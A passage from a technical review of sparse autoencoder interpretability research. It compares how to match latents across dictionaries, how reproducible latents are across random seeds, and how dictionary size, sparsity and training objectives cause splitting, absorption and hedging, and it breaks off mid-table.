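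The choice between the two rules has made little difference in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same fraction of shared latents with either rule. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their rule with one-to-one matching, the overlap between the two sets of matched latents was 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. But both comparisons use cosines between weights, so they do not test whether matched latents are active on the same inputs.

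*Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests this more directly with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It pairs latents either by decoder similarity or by their average activation on each of 50,000 images, and ranks several training methods by how consistent their dictionaries are. Both pairings give the same ranking, though they could still disagree about individual latents. Averaging over an image also makes two latents look alike if one responds to a dog's head and the other to its tail.

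### A single score for two dictionaries

To summarise a one-to-one matching in one number, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of n latents each, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) max Σ |dⱼ·dₖ|

where the sum runs over the matched pairs and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. Despite its name, it is an average of absolute cosines between decoder vectors and doesn't involve activations. In a test on a language model, the cosines did reflect meaning. Another model rated how similar the automatic explanations of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 3.3 for those between 0.19 and 0.34.

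PW-MCC is an average, so a score of 0.8 could mean that every pair of latents has a cosine of 0.8, or that four fifths of the latents match perfectly and the rest not at all. The score for unrelated dictionaries also depends on the number of latents and dimensions. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues compared learned dictionaries with 16 true features in eight dimensions. The best of 16 random vectors in eight dimensions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with a given vector. One-to-one matching would lower this somewhat, but the standard ReLU autoencoder's score of 0.63 in that test is little evidence that it recovered anything. With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, as in their language-model experiment, the best random match has an absolute cosine of about 0.15.

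PW-MCC can also be low when the autoencoders recover the true features well. When Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 latents for 80 true features, the match with the true features was 0.95, but the match between runs was 0.77. They attribute the gap to the spare latents, because several latents can match the same feature well and different runs learn different ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the 0.95 counts only the 80 best-matched latents and the 0.77 counts all 160.

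Finally, the score weights every latent equally, regardless of how much it contributes to the reconstruction. In the language-model experiment, the 33 latents active on more than about 2.7 per cent of tokens had an average matched cosine of 0.96, but they hardly affected the score because they made up only 0.2 per cent of the latents.

### When one latent corresponds to several

Suvorikova and colleagues replace pairs with a plan that can divide a latent among several counterparts. Each latent first receives a mass aⱼ, which is its share of the dictionary's total energy, meaning the average of its squared activation. The masses in the other dictionary are bₖ. The plan P assigns an amount Pⱼₖ of latent j's mass to latent k, so that everything is used up on both sides:

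Σₖ Pⱼₖ = aⱼ and Σⱼ Pⱼₖ = bₖ

Among all such plans, they choose the one that minimises

Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ + ε KL(P ‖ a⊗b)

The cost cⱼₖ is 2(1 − activation similarity), so it is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that are never active together. The method is a form of optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The second term measures how far the plan is from spreading each latent's mass over all its counterparts in proportion to their size. This term makes the plan quick to compute, and ε sets how strongly it encourages spreading.

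If a Monday latent in one dictionary corresponds to three in another, each with a third of its energy, the plan sends a third of its mass to each. Its activation similarity with each of the three is √(1/3), or 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject all three matches. The plan also shows absorption. If a fifth of a dog latent's energy comes from labradors, and the other dictionary represents those inputs with a separate labrador latent, the plan sends a fifth of the dog latent's mass to that latent. These shares are exact when the latents involved are considered on their own, but they can change in a full dictionary, where all latents compete for the same counterparts.

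The clearest real example comes from TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. Suvorikova and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 latents from several seeds. Two of these autoencoders each had a latent that responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's mass. The second latent's share of its dictionary's energy was therefore about 1.8 times the first's, and almost half of the second latent's mass came from other latents. A matching rule would pair the two latents without recording this asymmetry.

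A high percentage does not always mean a close match, because all of a latent's mass has to be assigned even if nothing in the other dictionary resembles it. The cost of each assignment therefore has to be checked too. The total cost also treats a clean split as a difference, since each part of the three-way Monday split has a cost of 0.85. The spreading term can also blur the plan considerably. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries for the language model Pythia-160M with themselves at ε = 0.10, less than 30 per cent of the mass stayed on the identical latent, compared with 99.8 per cent for the TinyStories-1M dictionaries.

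The plan also shows where two dictionaries differ. For three larger models, the researchers grouped each dictionary's latents by energy. The lowest-energy latents, which are active rarely or weakly, held about 10 per cent of the total energy but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the cost. The few highest-energy latents, most of which responded to punctuation and common function words, held about half of the total energy and accounted for 16 to 29 per cent of the cost. The comparison used ε = 0.10, so blurring may have contributed to these figures, but the low-energy latents' share of the cost exceeded their share of the energy in all 35 autoencoders.

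The results of all these rules also depend heavily on the similarity measure. For the same TinyStories-1M dictionaries, nearest-neighbour matching with a threshold of 0.7 found counterparts for about 1 per cent of latents using decoder similarity. Using activation similarity, it found counterparts for 29 per cent on family stories and 31 per cent on animal stories. Some of the activation matches may only reflect how often the latents are active, since 16 of the 64 latents are active on every token.

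### Two tilings of one circle

Two latents can also have closely matching decoder vectors but different activations. The following example is an original calculation, not a result from the literature. Seven latents tile a circle evenly, one latent is active at a time, and all points on the circle are equally common. A second run produces the same tiling rotated by a random angle, because every rotation has the same loss.

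The nearest counterpart in the other run is then at most 25.7 degrees away. The table compares the measures for no rotation, for the average distance and for the largest distance. Transport costs are for ε close to zero.

| Distance to nearest counterpart | Decoder similarity | Inputs in common | Activation similarity | PW-MCC | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
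| 12.9° | 0.97 | 75% | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 25.7° | 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A decoder similarity threshold of 0.7 therefore gives a full match at every rotation. Also checking the encoder vectors doesn't help, because they rotate by the same angle. But at the largest distance, each latent shares only half of its inputs with its counterpart and is equally close to another latent on the other side.

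The PW-MCC of 1.00 in the last row results from taking absolute values. With seven latents, a rotation of 25.7 degrees puts a latent of the second run exactly opposite each latent of the first. The absolute cosine between opposite latents is 1, so the best matching therefore pairs every latent with one that is active only on the far side of the circle. Song and colleagues use absolute values so that a vector's sign doesn't matter, but this causes the same kind of mismatch as in Bal's experiment. Keeping the sign would give a PW-MCC of 0.90.

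Li's limit is much stricter. Applied to the vectors that the latents add, it accepts a counterpart only within about 6.7 degrees, which happens for roughly one random rotation in four. Combining several latents from the other run doesn't solve the problem. At the largest distance, the best weighted sum of all seven latents still has an error of 0.60, because each of the two overlapping latents is also active on inputs where the original is inactive. Similarly, Li found that in the vision encoders, even a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary almost never reproduced the effect of a weakly matched latent. Rotated tilings would produce this result for latents whose decoder vectors match closely, but Li's weak matches had low cosines, so most of them probably need another explanation.

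## Retraining with a different random seed

The evidence that a latent is a feature of the network is stronger if the latent appears again in a second training run. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that most latents do not reappear. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same layer, with the same text in the same order, varying only the initial weights, and counted the shared latents with their strict rule for encoder and decoder vectors.

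Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42 per cent of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent.

Training more autoencoders reveals some of the missing counterparts, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. So some latents must be much easier to reproduce than others.

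A latent that appears in only one run can still have a clear meaning. In one Pythia-160M dictionary, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to groups of characters inside longer, often foreign words, so anyone who had trained only that autoencoder would have missed the country-name latent. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their high scores, and latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average. They conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up activation space but doesn't list all the features a model truly uses.

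### Why one study found 30 per cent and another 0.80

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. Their TopK autoencoders had PW-MCC scores of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. PW-MCC is an average cosine similarity, so these scores don't mean that about 80 per cent of the latents recur.

The difference in measures can't explain the whole gap between an average cosine of 0.79 and a share of 30 per cent. The two figures could be compatible if the remaining 70 per cent of latents had cosines just below 0.7, but the cosines Paulo and Belrose measured were mostly either high or low.

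For Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues also report how many matched pairs fall into each of five ranges of cosine. Together with the average of 0.82, these counts imply that between 54 and 83 per cent of the pairs have a cosine above 0.7. This is still higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but they also required the encoder vectors to match, which lowers their figure.

Width probably explains part of the remaining difference. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger dictionaries, and on Pythia-160M they used twice as many latents as Song and colleagues. But width can't be the only reason, because the Gemma dictionaries had 65,536 latents and still scored 0.79.

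Agreement also usually falls as the number of active latents, k, rises. Song and colleagues tried values of k from 20 to 640 and reported the one with the highest agreement, which was 20 for Pythia-160M. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three values of k on the smaller Pythia-70M. The share of latents with a match in both other runs was 64 per cent at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16 per cent recurred.

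Longer training increases agreement, so the difference in training data should have led Paulo and Belrose to find the higher agreement. Both teams used text from the Pile, but Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and Song and colleagues on 500 million. The layers also differed. So the gap comes partly from the measure and partly from the smaller dictionary and the choice of k, but the published figures don't show exactly how much each contributes. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average cosine, the share above 0.7 and the stricter encoder-and-decoder share together, which makes such comparisons easier.

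The two studies also disagree about which type of autoencoder is more reproducible. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with scores of only 0.47 and 0.57 for ReLU on their two models. Many of their ReLU latents were rarely or never active, which lowered the average score because such latents have learned little that another run could reproduce. The best L1 penalty for Pythia-160M was also the strongest they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher.

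### Reappearance across 96 runs

With two runs, a latent either has a counterpart or it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough autoencoders to estimate a probability for each latent. All 96 used TopK with k = 64, had 16,384 latents and learned from the same billion tokens at layer 7 of GPT-2. For latent i in one run, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = (other runs containing a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to dᵢ) / 95

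A latent is stable if it has a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs (91 or more of the 95) and unstable if it has a match in at most 5 per cent (four or fewer). By this definition, 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two of these autoencoders share about 75 per cent of their latents, although only 52 per cent are stable. The 38 per cent that are neither stable nor unstable must reappear in roughly six runs out of ten. The exact split is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 45 per cent stable and 8 per cent unstable for the same model, layer and dictionary size.

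Lim and colleagues call a latent stable if it has a match in both of two other runs, which is a more lenient test than the larger study's because it uses fewer runs. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.8 passes this test 64 per cent of the time but would not be stable in the larger study. This difference affects the comparison between the 52 per cent and the 57 per cent that Lim and colleagues found at a neighbouring layer of GPT-2.

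### What the unstable latents respond to

Unstable latents are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also counted words in the latents' automatic explanations, leaving out explanations that predicted activity poorly. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tor" or "Div", and typical stable ones to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". GPT-5 tried to tell from the explanation alone whether a latent was stable, and was right for 88 of 100 latents, 50 of which were stable and 50 unstable.

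To test how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set each group to zero separately and measured the damage to the reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower frequency. Removing the unstable latents hardly changed the share of variance explained, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The same happened to GPT-2's next-token predictions when they fed the damaged reconstructions back into the model.

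On average, four unstable latents together are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. The unstable latents therefore contribute less each time they are active, and they are also active less often. But the test measures an average over ordinary text, so removing a latent that distinguishes two rare classes could ruin that distinction while barely affecting the average.

Frequency is a poor predictor of whether an individual latent will recur. Lim and colleagues scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so chance is 0.5. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M, while neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, scored 0.82. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones.

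Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an isolated direction seemed easier to find and a crowded region seemed to leave more freedom to rotate. A crowded latent could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they compared activations on the same text. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of almost zero.

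The typical correlation between nearest counterparts is about 0.76 for the randomly rotated tilings of a circle in the previous section. Most of the stable latents on Pythia-70M match their counterparts more closely than this, so such tilings can't explain most of them.

### Autoencoder type, layer and length of training

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with other types of autoencoder at the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

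| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
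| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The results support Paulo and Belrose on ReLU and TopK. The most stable dictionaries reconstruct the activations least well. Within TopK, a larger k improves reconstruction but makes the latents less stable.

However, the trade-off is not strict. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents. ReLU with 91 active latents comes within one percentage point of the variance explained by TopK with 32 and is much more stable, but it uses almost three times as many active latents. TopK and BatchTopK give nearly identical results, so it makes little difference whether the limit on active latents applies to each token or to a whole batch.

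The layer affects stability about as much as the type does. In TopK dictionaries of the same size, 22 per cent of latents were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3 per cent at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, only 0.5 per cent were unstable. Stability did not improve with depth in the same steady way in Pythia-160M.

Longer training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data for their main TopK setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early on and then levelled off, dropping only from 9.8 per cent after 1 billion tokens to about 8 per cent after 10 billion. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

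Reconstruction settles much sooner than the latents do, so a good reconstruction does not show that another run would find the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK autoencoders were already close to the reference in reconstruction after 5 million tokens, but only 2 per cent of their latents had a strict match in it. After 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

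Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on part of the data and training on all of it approach the same dictionary as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best dictionary and that this dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. The plateau at 8 per cent suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails. The second fails for a uniform circle, for example.

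All these runs received their data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so shuffling the data differently for each run might lower the figures.

### A network with random weights

Some agreement between runs could come from the training method or the text rather than from what the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. The data order and the vocabulary of the text were the same for both networks, so they can't explain why latents are stable in the trained GPT-2.

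The automatic explanations did not reveal the difference, because latents from the random network could also receive explanations that predicted their activity well. This is possible because the random network still receives different tokens, and a latent can respond to a recognisable set of them even though the network has learned nothing. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a latent would reappear after retraining.

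### Subspaces that recur

If an unstable latent is missing from the other runs, its direction may be absent there, or those runs may have covered the same region with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second explanation is often correct, based on three measurements of the decoder vectors.

One is the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. If the singular values of the set, each divided by their sum, are p₁, p₂, …, it is

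exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

If the vectors spread evenly over 50 dimensions, the effective rank is 50. In the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones.

A simple classifier trained on decoder vectors alone could recognise unstable latents, with an F1 score of about 0.67 to 0.73 depending on how strictly "unstable" was defined. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.18. The classifier worked almost as well on a dictionary from another seed. Unstable latents therefore lie in a recognisable part of the space of decoder vectors, and this part is similar across runs.

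Finally, they took the r directions that best describe the unstable latents of one run and measured how much of another run's unstable latents these directions capture:

‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

Here X contains the decoder vectors of the unstable latents in the other run, and P projects them onto the r directions. The result was close to that obtained with the other run's own best r directions. So the subspace largely stays the same across seeds, even though the individual directions that span it change.

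This subspace is very large, though, with an effective rank of 450 to 500, or about 60 per cent of all the dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of any vector's squared length on average. The subspace also contains all the unstable latents, from word beginnings to punctuation, so its recurrence doesn't show that a particular small group of latents, such as those for the weekdays, spans the same plane in every run.

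Lim and colleagues present their activation test as evidence against the subspace account, because a stable latent's match is active on the same tokens and isn't just a nearby direction. But they tested only latents that had a match. Gerasimov and colleagues' account mainly concerns latents without a match, so both findings can be right.

### Twenty features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions to test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features with strength 1. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 8 on this data from several seeds.

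The 80 ordinary features reappeared in almost every run, and their latents closely matched the true directions. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and their latents matched the true directions less well. However, the subspace of these latents was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

On average, an input contains 1.6 of the features in the plane, and about half of the inputs contain two or more. The sum of two such features is another point in the plane, and many other pairs of directions could produce it. An autoencoder can therefore represent the plane without finding the 20 directions.

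However, rotation within the plane doesn't fully explain the figure of 0.25. Two directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 when they are within 45.6 degrees of each other. If every run had four evenly spaced latents in the plane, each latent would always have a match in the other runs. With 20 latents at random angles, each would have a match 99.7 per cent of the time. So either most of the latents point partly out of the plane, or each run has very few latents inside it. The model does produce unstable latents in a partly recurring subspace, but the differences between runs are more complicated than a rotation of axes within the same plane.

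The true directions can still be partly recovered from the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the reconstruction from the input and added that latent's vector back. If the other latents are correct, the remainder is close to the true feature. Grouping these remainders into 20 clusters gave directions that matched the true features much better than the latents had. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder with the new directions did not improve the reconstruction.

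A shared subspace can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't prove it causes every case in GPT-2. Unlike the synthetic features, weekdays rarely occur together in one token, so the sums that make the 20 directions hard to find would seldom arise.

### Which classes end up together

These results suggest that a new seed can change which classes share a latent without changing the subspace the classes occupy. One example is the earlier dictionary with four latents for the seven weekdays, one active at a time. It has seven equally good solutions, all spanning the same plane, and each pairs up six of the days and leaves a different one on its own. The table, again an original calculation, gives the chance that another run contains a match for a given latent if each run ends in one of the seven solutions at random.

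| Latent | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Same days |
|---|---|---|
| One that covers a pair of days | 5 in 7 | 3 in 7 |
| One that covers a single day | 7 in 7 | 1 in 7 |

The latent for a single day would count as perfectly stable, even though that day has its own latent in only one run out of seven. In the other runs, its match is a latent that the day shares with a neighbouring day. A high reappearance probability therefore doesn't guarantee that the same classes share a latent in every run. Detecting this change requires comparing the inputs that activate the latents.

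None of these studies tracked a fixed list of named classes across retrained autoencoders. Li came closest with the vision encoders. For between 8 and 58 per cent of the sampled latents, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size, all four other runs contained a matching latent whose removal changed the output in nearly the same way. Li also asked whether such latents keep their names from one run to another, but could name too few latents from the images' object labels to answer.

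Explanations of individual latents give some indication of which words share a latent across runs. In the study by Paulo and Belrose, two runs each had a single latent for several adverbs of frequency, such as "often", and the two latents had a similarity of 0.97. The stable latents of GPT-2 include one for "and" and "or" and one for the names of languages, such as English, Spanish and Arabic. The unstable ones include a latent for words starting with "Whit" or "Wal". These explanations of GPT-2 latents come from a single run, so they don't show whether "Whit" and "Wal" have separate latents in other runs. They are therefore not enough to conclude that related words share a latent in every run while unrelated fragments share one by accident.

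Ghosh and colleagues used probes that each try to detect a concept, chosen in advance, from a single latent. On Gemma 2 2B, the probes were about as accurate with a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens as with one trained on 500 million, even though very few latents matched between the two. A concept can therefore remain easy to detect from a single latent even when most latents change. The runs differed in their training data, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of changing the seed. The best latent is also chosen separately for each concept, and accuracy on one concept doesn't show which other classes activate the same latent.

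A fairly simple experiment is missing for the weekdays: training many autoencoders with different seeds on one layer that has a clear circle of days, and recording which latents are active on which days in each run. Counting how often Monday and Tuesday share a latent would show how much the seed changes the grouping, and comparing the planes that the latents span would show whether the circle is preserved across seeds.

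## How dictionary size, sparsity and the training objective change the result

Changing a dictionary's size can alter its latents more than changing the seed does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. When two dictionaries had the same size but different seeds, 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Only 57 per cent of the latents in a 1,536-latent dictionary had such a counterpart in a dictionary half that size.

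### Latents that split, recombine or have no counterpart

An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can take a latent from a large autoencoder and add its term to a smaller one's reconstruction. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. A fall in error means the latent supplies something the smaller dictionary lacks, while a rise means the sum now contains the same thing twice. Most of the 657 latents without a counterpart lowered the error, and adding all of them lowered it by almost 10 per cent.

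One of the 657 latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens that activate this latent, the smaller autoencoder's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger autoencoder's is 0.29 higher. So a class without its own latent may be missing from a small dictionary instead of sharing a latent with a similar class.

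The other 879 latents represent information that the smaller dictionary already captures. Some are narrower versions of a single broad latent, which is ordinary splitting. Others are close to several latents of the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combine those latents, as the "red circle" latents do in the experiments on synthetic data. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has six latents for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one has nine latents for the combinations. The larger dictionary splits "blue" into blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, but each new latent also merges a colour with a shape.

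To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active for each decoder vector. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the explanations of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the latent's own explanation from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the ordinary latents of a small dictionary.

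A large dictionary therefore reuses directions, but the evidence that "Einstein" is not a feature in its own right is weaker. The meta-latents explain only 55 per cent of the variance of the decoder vectors, and the remaining variance may include a part specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. The squared error fell from 2.72 with their smallest dictionary to 1.14 with their largest, while the number of active latents stayed between about 35 and 44. But accuracy did not rise steadily with dictionary size when they used the best single latent to detect known classes in eight datasets.

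### Words that a first-letter latent misses

In absorption, a general latent does not activate because a more specific latent already supplies its contribution. In theory, this lowers the training loss. *A is for Absorption* confirms that training finds this solution, using an autoencoder with four latents and data with four orthogonal features. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latents for those two showed absorption, but the autoencoder still recovered the other two features.

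To study absorption in language models, the researchers grouped words by their first letter, which anyone can check. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", trained a linear classifier on the activations at the word's token, and looked for latents that matched the classifier's direction for each letter.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which represents the word "short", was active instead. The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on the words that activated it, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.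 Removing latent 1085 strongly affected the model's preference for the answer "S", but removing it had little effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" direction out of its decoder vector.

One latent represents both the word "short" and part of a much larger class, and the latent for the larger class has an exception that isn't in its label. The same study found a less harmful separation, in which one latent responded to words with a lowercase "l" and another to words with a capital "L".

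The usual tests for splitting and absorption start with the latents that best predict a letter. To detect splitting, *A is for Absorption* adds latents to the classifier one at a time, and *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the threshold as an F1 improvement of 0.03 per added latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts full absorption only when all the letter's main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the activation's component along the letter direction. These cut-offs exclude milder cases, but a broader score also counts partial absorption.

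Measured absorption rates vary a great deal between networks. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average absorption score of 0.19 for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where 0 means no absorption. At layer 20 the score was 0.11 for Gemma, 0.15 for Llama 3 8B and 0.007 for Qwen3 8B. A low score for a new type of autoencoder therefore shows little unless it is compared with scores for other autoencoders on the same network and layer.

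### Too few latents

A dictionary can also be too small to separate features that occur together. The examples in this part and the next are original calculations. Suppose dog images are rare, and half of them show a lead, compared with 2 per cent of other images. Suppose also that the network represents "dog" and "lead" at right angles, both with strength 1, and that the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for leads.

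The decoder's constant term, c in the formula for the reconstruction, can supply 0.02 of "lead", the average amount in other images. If the dog latent has the same activation on every dog image, the best decoder vector supplies the average difference between dog images and other images, which is "dog" plus 0.48 of "lead". This vector is 26 degrees from the network's dog direction. Researchers call this hedging, because the latent adds some "lead" to the reconstruction of every dog image to reduce the average error.

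Hedging also occurs when features are negatively correlated. If images of cats never contain a lead but 20 per cent of other images do, the best decoder vector for a cat latent is the "cat" direction minus 0.2 times the "lead" direction.

In this example, the latent can be active on exactly the right images, so a label based on its top examples would be correct. But its decoder vector is wrong, so using it to add "dog" to an image without a lead would also add part of a lead. A separate latent for leads would fix this, but enlarging the whole dictionary also makes room for specific latents that absorb general ones.

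### Too few or too many active latents

Even with the right number of latents, a badly chosen k can merge classes. Suppose a dictionary has two latents, and 40 per cent of images have only the feature "blue", 40 per cent have only "circle", and 20 per cent have both. An image then has 1.2 features on average. The two features have directions at right angles, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present.

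With TopK and k = 1, the correct dictionary drops one of the features from every blue circle, giving an average squared error of 0.20. A dictionary with one latent pointing exactly at "blue" and the other 22.5 degrees from "circle" toward "blue" reduces the error to 0.12. Only the second latent is active on blue circles, so the blue latent is active only on blue images but misses a third of them. Swapping the roles of the two features gives a dictionary with the same error, so the random seed can determine whether blue circles activate the latent for "blue" or the one for "circle".

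With k = 2, the correct dictionary reconstructs everything exactly, but so do many others. If each latent is rotated 10 degrees from its feature, away from the other feature, the two latents can still reconstruct every image exactly with positive activations. Both latents are then active on every image, including plain blue ones, yet the loss is the same as with the correct directions.

BatchTopK with an average of 1.2 active latents avoids both problems in this example. The correct dictionary uses one latent for each single feature and two for each blue circle, which averages exactly 1.2. No other dictionary of two latents reconstructs everything without exceeding that average. In a language model, however, nobody knows the average number of features per token, so researchers can't simply set the right value.

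In *A is for Absorption*, latents for a word's first letter tended to respond only to words with the right letter, but miss many of them, when the dictionary had few active latents. With many active latents, they caught more of these words but also responded to wrong ones. The average F1 score was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The researchers warn against treating these values as ideal because the results differed between letters.

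### Objectives that discourage absorption

If absorption lowers the ordinary loss, one remedy is to change the loss. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, requires the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. Wang and colleagues write its objective as

Σ p(ℓ)‖x − x̂(ℓ)‖²

where x̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction from only the first ℓ latents, and the sum covers a few group sizes with weights p(ℓ). If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" in a later one, silencing the general latent on "short" increases the error whenever the first group has to work alone. But the first group is itself a small dictionary, so it has a reason to hedge. A dog latent in it may include some "lead" even if a later group has a lead latent.

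Jin and colleagues take another approach with C²R, short for Cross-sample Consistency Regularization. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar decoder vector and add a penalty proportional to

ρᵢⱼ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between the decoder vectors of latents i and j, or zero if the cosine is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the length of the vector of latent i's activations over a batch of inputs. If one latent is active on 100 inputs with strength 1, this length is 10. If two latents with the same decoder vector are each active on half of those inputs with strength 1, their lengths add up to 14.1. An L1 penalty is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't favor the single latent.

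Jin and colleagues prove their guarantee for the sum of the two lengths, without the factor ρᵢⱼ². That sum is lowest when there is some absorption. For a pair with their median ratio between the general and the specific feature's contributions, the minimum occurs when the specific latent has taken over about a tenth of the general feature. Including ρᵢⱼ² changes this, because the penalty is then zero when the two decoder vectors are at right angles. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pushing decoder vectors apart, which an earlier method, OrtSAE, does directly by penalising the cosines between them.

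The table compares the methods on Gemma 2 2B, with results averaged over five training runs. The output score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions when it replaces the activations, and the best score is 1.

| Training method | Absorption | Average cosine with nearest latent | Output score |
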